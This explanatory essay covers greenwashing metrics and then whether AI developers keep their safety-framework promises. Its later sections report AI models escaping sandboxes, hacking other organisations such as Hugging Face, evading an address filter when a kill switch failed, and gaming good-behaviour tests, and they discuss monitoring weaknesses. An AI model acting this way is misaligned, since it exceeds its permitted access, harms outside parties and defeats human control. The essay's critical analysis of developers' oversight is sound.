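Few outsiders can visit a company's sites or interview its lawyers, so most have to work from published scores and records. They usually compare how much a company discloses with how well it performs. *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* (Yu, Luu and Chen, 2020) turned this comparison into a formula. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger) reviewed 111 studies that measure greenwashing and found that 30 used the formula, more than used any other measure.

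### Disclosure minus performance

Yu and colleagues took two scores for each of 1,925 large companies. Bloomberg's disclosure score runs from 0.1 to 100 and counts how much ESG data a company publishes, whether the figures are good or bad. For performance they used ASSET4, after adjusting it so that environmental, social and governance matters had the same weights in both scores. The average company scored 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance, so subtracting one raw score from the other would mean little. They therefore standardised each score, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread):

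$$\text{gap} = \frac{D - \bar{D}}{\sigma_D} - \frac{P - \bar{P}}{\sigma_P}$$

A company's disclosure score is $D$ and its performance score is $P$. Yu and colleagues treat a positive gap, $D - P$, as greenwashing and a negative one as a sign that the company understates its achievements.

The three builders below are invented, as are the standard deviations of 10 for disclosure and 20 for performance. The averages are real.

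| Builder | Disclosure | Performance | Standardised disclosure | Standardised performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | 53 | 58 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Birch | 33 | 78 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Calder | 18 | 28 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

Ashdown publishes much more than most companies and performs no better than average, so the formula marks it as a greenwasher. Calder performs worst of the three but has no gap, because it also publishes very little. That is reasonable for a measure of decoupling, since Calder hardly claims to be responsible. But an investor who read the gap as a measure of conduct would prefer Calder to Ashdown, even though Ashdown behaves better.

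Ashdown may not have misled anyone. Bloomberg also gives credit for disclosing unflattering figures, so Ashdown may have earned its high disclosure score by reporting every injury at its sites.

### Where the gap goes wrong

The gap stays the same when every company makes the same symbolic gain, as does a correlation between scores and pollution. If every company gains 20 disclosure points, the average also rises by 20, so no company's standardised score changes. Because each standardised score averages zero by construction, the average gap must be about zero whatever the companies do. It was 0.04 in Yu and colleagues' sample.

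Lublóy and colleagues recommend standardising the scores within each industry, because industries differ in what they disclose and in how raters score them. In the original sample, materials and energy companies had the largest average gaps, at about 0.15. Yu and colleagues subtracted these industry averages before looking for the causes of greenwashing, but most later researchers standardised across the whole sample and usually adjusted for industry only afterwards. Standardising within industries makes it easier to see which builder stands out from other builders, but it also sets the average for builders at zero, even if all of them have improved only their reporting. Detecting that requires a measure that isn't relative to the industry average, such as injuries per million hours worked.

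A more basic problem is that ASSET4's performance score includes many items that measure documents. If Ashdown's new policies had also raised its performance score from 58 to 78, its gap would have been 1.0 instead of 2.0, even though nothing had improved at its sites. The more credit the score gives for documents, the smaller a symbolic company's gap will look.

Researchers disagree about what the ASSET4 score measures. Seventeen of the 30 studies that Lublóy and colleagues found used it, or the same product under a later owner's name, to represent what companies do. Ghitti and colleagues used Refinitiv's version to represent what companies promise.

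Governance scores can distort a result. Japanese companies averaged 11 out of 100 for governance and South Korean companies 13, against 51 for the whole sample. Both countries had high disclosure scores, and Yu and colleagues suggested that companies there may be more likely to greenwash. But the governance score reflects a company's "systems and processes", so the low figures may only mean that Japanese and Korean boards are organised differently from the boards the rater had in mind.

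Using one provider's data for both words and deeds creates another difficulty, because an analyst who overlooks a company's sustainability report lowers both scores. Ten of the studies in the review built a gap from individual data points, all from ASSET4, and nine of them used such data points for both words and deeds. Researchers also have to decide which items count as deeds, and one pair of researchers included vision and strategy.

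Openness can widen the gap between a company's disclosure score and its performance score. A builder that starts to publish its accidents gains disclosure points, but it also gives raters and journalists more faults to record, which may lower its performance score. A builder that has the same accidents but doesn't publish them sees neither change.

### What companies leave out, and what others catch

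Other researchers look for omissions. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou developed a measure of selective disclosure, which Lublóy and colleagues found in 11 studies. It is the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company publishes, minus the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators cover. If a company publishes eight of ten indicators, but the two it omits account for 90% of the damage, its score is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. This works well for spotting a company that reports its paper recycling but omits its carbon emissions. It does not measure conduct, though, because a company that halved all its pollution and published the same indicators would get the same score.

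Xia and colleagues used a simpler test. They compared companies' reports with official records of environmental penalties and counted a company as a greenwasher if it had paid a fine and did not mention it. The test requires a regulator that finds and publishes violations, and it works badly where the law already forces companies to disclose their fines.

Lublóy and colleagues counted 120 measures of greenwashing in 111 studies. All but nine only pick out companies that seem likely to greenwash, without identifying a particular misleading statement. The other nine use actual incidents, such as penalties or news reports. Results from incident data depend heavily on the search method. ESMA found 257 cases of greenwashing in RepRisk's incident descriptions by searching for the word itself, while two experts who read the descriptions found 630.

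Two of the studies treated having a responsible marketing policy as a sign that a company did not greenwash. A company could therefore pass this check just by publishing a policy.

### Signs that a gain is symbolic

An outsider cannot use any of these measures to determine whether one company's higher score this year reflects better conduct, and has to examine the increase itself.

The first step is to find out which items raised a company's score. If a builder's score rose by 20 points and all 20 came from document items, the rise contains no direct evidence about conduct on its sites, though that conduct may catch up later. This check requires item-level data, which Lublóy and colleagues say ASSET4 supplies and other ESG raters do not.

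A score gain is also more suspicious when it comes straight after a rater changes its criteria, as the same-month rises in Sustainalytics scores did, or just before a scoring deadline. But many companies publish their annual and sustainability reports at the same time every year, so gains from real improvements will cluster around those dates too. It helps to check whether the company also improved on criteria that had not changed.

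The most informative sign of decoupling is that outcomes measured by someone other than the company do not change after a fair delay. How long is fair depends on the promise, since some changes take much longer than others. An outsider should choose the delay before looking at the results, because otherwise anyone can always say that the company needs a little longer.

Small numbers make this sign hard to read. If a builder has about 20 injuries a year, chance alone will typically move the count by four or five. A halving would stand out with two years of records before the policy and two years after, but a fall of a fifth would need about nine years on each side. So an injury rate that looks flat for three years is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but not against a modest one. Better safety management can also raise recorded injuries, if workers start to report cuts and sprains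 they used to ignore. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to overlook, but they are rarer, so chance makes changes in them even harder to detect.

A gain that only one rater records is somewhat suspicious, but raters disagree so often that it is weak evidence of decoupling. Ghitti and colleagues used disagreement between raters as a measure of greenwashing, but Lublóy and colleagues object that most of this disagreement comes from the raters' different methods. Agreement can also be misleading, because several raters may have raised their scores after reading the same new policy. The most useful second opinion comes from a rater that uses different evidence, such as court cases.

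Finally, the wording of a company's commitments can help reveal decoupling. A builder that says "We strive to minimise injuries wherever practicable" has committed to nothing that anyone could check. A serious commitment would name a threshold (fewer than three injuries per million hours by 2028), a budget, a person responsible and an outside auditor. However, lawyers often make sincere companies hedge, so hedged wording does not prove decoupling. Hedged wording is also a problem in AI developers' safety frameworks. A precise promise may also be empty, but outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

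### Measuring vague promises

Reading thousands of reports for vague wording takes a long time, so researchers have automated it. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, used ClimateBERT, a language model that they trained on about two million paragraphs of news, scientific abstracts and company reports. The model finds climate commitments in a company's annual report and sorts them into specific and non-specific ones. The Cheap Talk Index is then

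$$\text{CTI} = \frac{\text{non-specific commitments}}{\text{all commitments}}$$

Bingler and colleagues measured cheap talk in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a voluntary standard for disclosing climate risks, had slightly more cheap talk than others. Companies targeted by the investor group Climate Action 100+ had about four to six percentage points less. In an earlier paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), the same researchers concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk and that its supporters reported climate risks selectively.

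If the index detects decoupling, companies with vaguer promises should do less about their emissions. Bingler and colleagues found no such link across 2010 to 2020, but from 2017 to 2020 total emissions grew faster at companies with vaguer promises. The link was weaker for emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they bought, which companies control most directly. The study compared companies in the same sector and year, so it does not show that a company's emissions rise when its language becomes vaguer.

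A company can also improve its index just by adding precise commitments, whether or not it keeps them. If five of its ten commitments are vague, it scores 50%. Adding ten precise ones lowers the score to 25%. Bingler and colleagues cite evidence that companies already adjust their wording to suit software that analyzes their reports.

Language models have made such adjustments very easy. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) asked a small OpenAI model to greenwash 100 of companies' answers to CDP's questions about emissions targets. Without an instruction not to invent anything, the model turned plans into completed actions. With that instruction, it wrote more clearly, elaborated on what the company had reported, and added unverifiable aspirations. An answer can therefore become more persuasive without becoming false, even if the company has done nothing new.

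Chuang and colleagues then used the same model as a judge. Greenwashed answers misled it less when it chose the better of two answers than when it marked each one from one to five. The researchers counted an answer as good if the company was on CDP's "A List" of climate leaders, which CDP compiles largely from companies' answers to its questionnaire. The experiment therefore shows that software can roughly reproduce CDP's judgement, but it does not test whether the software or CDP can recognise a company that is cutting its emissions.

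*Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text-based methods for detecting greenwashing, reports that there is no large collection of real cases on which to test them. Most of the studies it covers measure how much text a company devotes to a topic rather than how much information the text contains.

Some recent work measures companies' language and emissions separately, then compares them. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) uses four classifiers to assess the reports of 828 US-listed companies for sentiment, commitment, specificity and the ambition of their targets, and relates the results to the companies' emissions and other characteristics. Separate measures are more informative than a single number because a reader can see whether a company sounds committed but gives no specifics.

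A single number can be misleading. *Measuring climate credibility?* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2026) examines an index that divides a company's emissions growth by how often its executives used climate language in the previous year's calls with investors. Suppose emissions grow by 6% at two companies, but executives at one used climate language three times as often. That company's index is one third of the other's, even though its words and emissions are further apart.

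Chortareas and colleagues are careful not to call their index a measure of greenwashing. It counts pairs of words, which may come from a promise or from a remark about flood risk. Their results also show how easily an association with such an index can be misleading. Companies with a higher value had a smaller share of bank debt, which might suggest that they were avoiding scrutiny from banks. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the association shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant.

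### Lower emissions on paper

Outcome items are better evidence than documents only if their figures reflect what actually happens. Reported emissions from purchased electricity often do not, because companies can lower them by buying renewable energy certificates.

A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it puts into the grid, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Suppose a builder uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so its emissions are 400 tonnes. If it buys 600 certificates, it can count 600 megawatt-hours as emission-free under accounting rules and report 160 tonnes, a cut of 60%, even though its offices use the same electricity from the same power stations as before.

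The emissions cut would be real if buying renewable energy certificates caused someone to build a wind farm. Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues point to research suggesting that certificates are usually too cheap, and their prices too uncertain, to influence investment. A company in a country with a dirty grid can buy them from an old Norwegian hydroelectric plant that would have run anyway.

In 2022, Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies reported that their emissions from purchased energy fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019, fast enough for the 1.5°C goal. Excluding the renewable energy certificates that probably had no effect on emissions, the fall was about 10%, mostly because the grids had become cleaner. Grist reported that the clothing company H&M's electricity became 66% cleaner by the company's own figures, while its emissions calculated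 from the local grids rose by nearly 30%.

The 10% figure depends on the assumption that ordinary certificates have no effect. Bjørn told Grist that there might be exceptions in specific contexts but that zero was about right globally. The researchers treated long-term power purchase agreements differently. In these contracts, a company promises to buy electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more, which can help the generator borrow money for a new plant.

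Outsiders can often check for this themselves. The accounting rules require two figures for scope 2 emissions, as the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, pointed out in *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022), its reply to the study. The market-based figure takes account of certificates, and the location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. If only the market-based figure falls, the company has probably changed what it buys on paper. But the location-based figure gives almost no credit to a company whose contract gets a new wind farm built.

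Stricter rules for certificates would change some companies' results considerably. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the figures of 206 companies, counting only certificates that came from nearby, from newer plants and from power purchase agreements. The companies' combined emissions reduction fell from 21% to 17%, a much smaller correction than in the earlier study. This may be because many of them were already buying ineffective certificates in their base year, typically 2019, so the stricter rules also raise their starting emissions. The share of companies behind on their targets still rose from 28% to 50%.

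The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the non-profit that writes the emissions reporting rules, has proposed that companies get credit only for clean electricity generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the electricity they use (Fortune, 2026). In April, more than 60 companies, including Apple and Amazon, asked for some of the possible changes to be optional (Insurance Journal, *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules*, 2026).

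Companies can also improve an outcome figure without certificates. If a builder sells its cement works, its emissions fall, even though the works may emit just as much under the new owner. Or a company can measure its progress from a year when its emissions were unusually high. Suppose it emitted 100 tonnes in its base year and 80 tonnes by the time it set a target of cutting emissions by 25% from the base year. It had already made four-fifths of the promised cut when it set the target. Cenedese and co-researchers proposed this fraction as a measure of greenwashing, but Lublóy and colleagues point out that it is also high for companies that made serious cuts before setting a target.

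### Checking one score gain

Suppose a builder's score rises from 52 to 64 in a year. An outsider should start by recalculating the new score with last year's criteria and weights. If that gives 60, the rater's changes account for four of the 12 points, and the company accounts for the other eight.

Next, the outsider should split those eight points by item. Suppose six come from a new safety policy and related documents, and two from lower emissions. The two emissions points seem to reflect an outcome, so the outsider should check them against the location-based figure, using the same base year and sites. If that figure has not changed and the company has no power purchase agreement, the two points came from certificates and are not evidence of better conduct.

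The remaining six points are for documents. Another published document cannot prove that the company carried out the policy, but the company may have records that are harder to produce for show, such as invoices for scaffolding, hours of training and logs of site inspections. An inspection log should contain failures, because inspectors who visit 200 building sites and never find a loose guardrail are probably not checking for them. If the company has no such records, or they show that the inspections did not take place, it has a policy-practice gap.

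If the company did carry out the policy, the outsider should next check whether it worked. This requires choosing an outcome that the company does not report itself, such as serious injuries in the regulator's files, deciding in advance how many years to allow, and comparing the company with other builders of similar size. Suppose serious injuries fall from 6 to 4 per million hours at the company and from 6 to 5 at the others. Half of the company's improvement then probably came from something that made the whole industry safer, not from the policy. If the company does no better than the others, it has a means-ends gap.

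If injuries fall more than at comparable companies, by too much to be chance, and are still down a few years later, that would be good evidence of real change. The evidence would be stronger if the company had introduced the policy at some sites before others and the early sites had improved first. If injuries fell before the company published anything, the sites are safer and the higher score is more accurate, but the policy did not cause the fall.

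When the regulator has no usable records and the company will not show its own, the outsider can tell that six of the points came from documents, but not whether the sites are any safer.

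## Whether AI developers do what their frameworks say

Outsiders can easily check some promises in AI developers' safety frameworks, such as a promise to publish test results. But usually only people inside the company know whether engineers stopped a training run when a model reached a danger threshold, or how managers treated an employee who complained that the run had continued.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and keeping it only requires writing a document. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on their safety practices. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments, which required them to publish a framework by February 2025. By June 2026, five had done so (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). China's Z.ai, which signed under its old name of Zhipu.ai, had not, and the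 reviewers told France's Mistral to publish a full framework. Two of the seven were therefore more than a year late.

This doesn't mean that developers generally break their word. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results of the index's previous edition. Despite its title, the article mostly describes companies falling short of "emerging global standards". A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fall short of those standards.

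### xAI's text and xAI's practice

xAI, which develops the Grok models, had committed to share its results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and reports its safety tests. It published one the following month. This was a policy-practice gap, though a short one. By the time it closed, people had been using the model for weeks, so nobody outside the company could have used the card to object to the release.

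SaferAI, a non-profit that scores the text of developers' frameworks, gave xAI 75% on each of two items among many, its speak-up culture and its disclosure of risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute, which also looks at evidence beyond the framework, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. A policy that encourages staff to report safety problems can't achieve much if hardly anyone has the job of looking for them.

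xAI may have a capable safety team that it never mentions. The institute works mainly from public information, and in 2026 xAI failed to return its survey for the first time since the index began. But a developer with such a team would normally have good reason to say so.

The reviewers also found that no procedure at xAI connects the thresholds in its framework to decisions about releasing a model. xAI could therefore find that a model had crossed a threshold and release it anyway without violating the framework. A rater who only counted broken promises would score xAI above a developer that occasionally failed to follow a stricter framework.

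### Whistleblowing at Meta

The institute uses three indicators for whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can report concerns safely in practice. A company can score well on the first two by publishing a good policy, but the third depends on its record.

Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality. But the reviewers thought that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta may not have broken its policy, because whistleblowing policies usually protect people who report problems through approved channels, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts what they say in public. Even so, an employee deciding whether to report a danger will probably think about what happened to other critics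 before looking up the policy.

Whistleblowing records are hard to score because outsiders hear only about cases that become public. The reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai and knew of no incidents there. Employees may have had nothing to report, or they may have been too frightened to speak.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even an inspector with full access would have trouble deciding whether a developer has kept its models safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A building inspector knows what a secure guardrail looks like, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned in training how to do well on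 such tests.

Outside evaluators therefore spend much of their time on the developer's own argument that the risk is acceptable. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if these judgments were wrong. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

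METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

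Why the risk is low makes a large difference to what happens next. Suppose that a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of one, is inclined to cause one, and gets past the safeguards. The risk is then roughly

$$P = c \times m \times s$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model is capable enough, $m$ is the probability that a capable model is also inclined to cause harm, and $s$ is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop it. Take two invented developers. At the first, $c$ is 1% and both $m$ and $s$ are 50%, so the risk is 0.25%. At the second, $c$ is 50%, $m$ is 10% and $s$ is 5%, so the risk is also 0.25%.

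Both developers could truthfully report the same low risk. But if the first develops a more capable model and $c$ rises to 50%, its risk rises to 12.5%, fifty times as high as before. A safety framework is meant to keep risk low as models become more capable, as it would stay at the second developer. The numbers are only illustrative, but METR's review suggests that Anthropic's risk in July was low for a reason more like the first developer's.

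METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a reassuring conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for long.

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit them, since describing a monitoring system's weaknesses would help people evade it. But a rater who relied on the public version would have overrated the monitoring. This is only one topic at one company, but it allows a rare comparison between what an AI developer published and what it showed an evaluator in private.

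The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not check whether the monitoring ran as described. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the process.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

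METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for such a speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

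If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone at the company decided to ignore the framework. METR reported that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. But a threshold has no effect until the company decides that a model has crossed it, and the company has commercial reasons to delay that decision.

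METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned the company's February report. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, partly because AI could substantially accelerate research well before it automated all of it. METR's later estimate suggests that this acceleration had begun by the autumn.

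Anthropic has since given evaluators better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun. But it kept the right to redact confidential information. In METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions.

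Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone. Only some developers have allowed anything comparable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working inside the companies. The other five companies in the *AI Safety Index* did not appear among the participants.

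### Lapses that Anthropic found itself

Some of the best evidence of gaps between policy and practice comes from the companies themselves. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is. The company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses from the same document, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

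Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On four occasions, the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

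Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

For several months, Anthropic could have sincerely said that it tested dangerous skills in isolation from the internet. Reading its policies could not have revealed the mistake, and neither could interviewing the people in charge, who did not know about it. The planned outside review was useful before the evaluators received the transcripts, because staff discovered a set of tests they had missed while preparing for it.

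A rater that deducted points for every reported lapse would penalize Anthropic for disclosing its own. The disclosures show that practice can fall short of policy even at the company whose framework got the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*, and they give no reason to think that the gaps are smaller at other companies.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is probably the best evidence that developers will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also announced new protocols to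 keep control of its models during training.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter limiting which internet addresses it could look up, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

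OpenAI did not train its best models for 11 days during a close race with its rivals, and it gave up revenue by holding back a model it had been preparing to release. If it had only wanted to look responsible, it could have published another policy. Its actions count against the view that developers' statements about safety are only public relations.

However, a careless company might well have paused too, which would make the pause weak evidence by Lyon and Montgomery's argument about costly actions. OpenAI had just lost control of a model for the second time in three months, and a developer whose agents break into other companies' systems can expect lawsuits whether or not it cares about safety. Lawmakers were also pressing the industry to slow down, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. The delay is somewhat stronger evidence than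 the pause because OpenAI acted before customers could use the model, whereas the pause followed an escape.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's framework influenced the decision. The Seoul commitments tie such a halt to thresholds set in advance. OpenAI instead linked its pause to a recent incident and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell when a company has become confident. OpenAI and several of its rivals have also weakened earlier pledges to pause, so any future pause will depend largely on their managers' judgment at the time.

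The August protocols did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI may not have finished implementing them, which would be a policy-practice gap, or they may have been in place and not worked, which would be a means-ends gap. OpenAI has since said that it runs frontier training without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An evaluator could time the shutdown, which makes this commitment much more useful than a promise to be confident.

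### Lists of costly actions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued more generally from actions that require sacrifice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses the exchange, in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had listed conduct that seemed to contradict the company's principles. His examples included heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' hacking on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted part of what it had said.

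Amodei replied with a list of actions that had cost Anthropic money. It had put very strict biological filters on its models, delayed the release of Mythos, supported a California AI safety law when this was politically risky, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei called some of Calvin's examples mistakes and others ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to take them.

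Safety frameworks neither require nor forbid most of the actions on both lists. A developer can support a good law while neglecting its own monitoring, or follow its framework exactly while lobbying against every law. The filters and the delayed release are closer to what frameworks promise, and Anthropic presumably lost some customers with legitimate biological questions because its filters were strict.

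Each side also chose its own examples. A better way to measure follow-through would be to list every checkable promise in a company's framework at the start of a year and count at the end how many the company had kept. This would include dull promises as well as dramatic ones, and neither the company nor its critics could leave out inconvenient cases.

### Framework grades and harm grades

The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison of all nine companies. Its reviewers graded each company on its safety framework and on "Current Harms", a category that includes its models' results on safety tests and its record of incidents. If better frameworks led to better conduct, we would expect companies with high framework grades to have high Current Harms grades too. The table gives the summer 2026 grades. Companies with the same grade are each given the average of their ranks.

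| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 1 | B− | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | C | 2.5 |
| Meta | C− | 4 | D− | 6.5 |
| xAI | D | 5 | F | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | D− | 6.5 | C− | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 6.5 | C− | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 8.5 | D− | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $x$ is a company's rank for its framework, $y$ is its rank for harms, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average ranks, the correlation is

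$$\rho = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For all nine companies, this comes to

$$\rho = \frac{43}{\sqrt{59 \times 58}} \approx 0.74$$

That is a fairly strong relationship. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contribute 28.5 of the 43 points in the numerator. If we leave them out and rank the other six again, almost nothing remains:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{16.5 \times 16}} \approx 0.06$$

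So the index separates three companies that do relatively well on both frameworks and harms from six that do not. Among those six, the grade for the framework has almost no relation to the grade for harms.

xAI has a published framework and the second-best framework grade of the six, but it failed on harms. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework, yet both got a C−, the best grade for harms outside the top three. Their D− for frameworks largely reflects the Chinese rules they operate under, according to the reviewers, who also credited both companies with some real safety work. Z.ai has some infrastructure for responding to incidents, and Alibaba's models did better than expected on benchmarks. An investor who used the existence of a framework to choose between xAI and these two would have picked the company with the worse record.

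Samples of nine and six companies are very small, though. With six, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. One company can also change the result a great deal, since removing xAI from the six raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.47. It is therefore about as uncertain that the lower-ranked companies show no relationship as it is that all nine show one.

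The higher figure may also be partly an artefact of the grading. The same panel graded both categories, although not every reviewer graded both, and reviewers could weight each indicator as they saw fit. A reviewer who has just read an impressive framework from Anthropic may judge the company's incidents more leniently. This would be the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings.

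The Current Harms grade is also a weak measure of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. The frameworks mostly concern severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. The grade covers benchmark results, privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, protection against tampering, known incidents and military use. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still get a poor grade because its models leak personal data. One reviewer called the category "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute thinks it understates the harm AI does.

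Changes over time would be more informative than one set of grades. In the previous edition, Cumming reported small improvements in areas such as risk assessment, while grades for current harms had fallen considerably, in large part because of incidents involving ChatGPT. That resembles the pattern in which procedures improve and results do not. But ChatGPT's huge user base was also growing, and a product with more users tends to have more incidents even if it is no more dangerous to each of them. In 2026 the institute added incidents and military use as indicators, so harm grades from the two editions do not measure quite the same thing.

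### Safeguards under attack

A separate test avoids the problem of a shared panel. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives July results for four developers' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The safeguards held at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose frameworks SaferAI scored highest, but those at Google and xAI could each be bypassed for under $300.

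This is evidence that framework scores carry some information about practice, and it concerns the kind of misuse that frameworks are supposed to prevent. Wealth probably does not explain the difference, since Google has far more money than Anthropic or OpenAI. But with only four developers, the same two would top both lists by chance one time in six. The result also does not show that the frameworks produced the stronger safeguards, because a developer that takes misuse seriously may both write a good framework and build good filters.

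Strong safeguards against misuse do not mean that a developer has its models under control. FAR.AI published its results in the same month that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

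## How AI developers' commitments are rewritten

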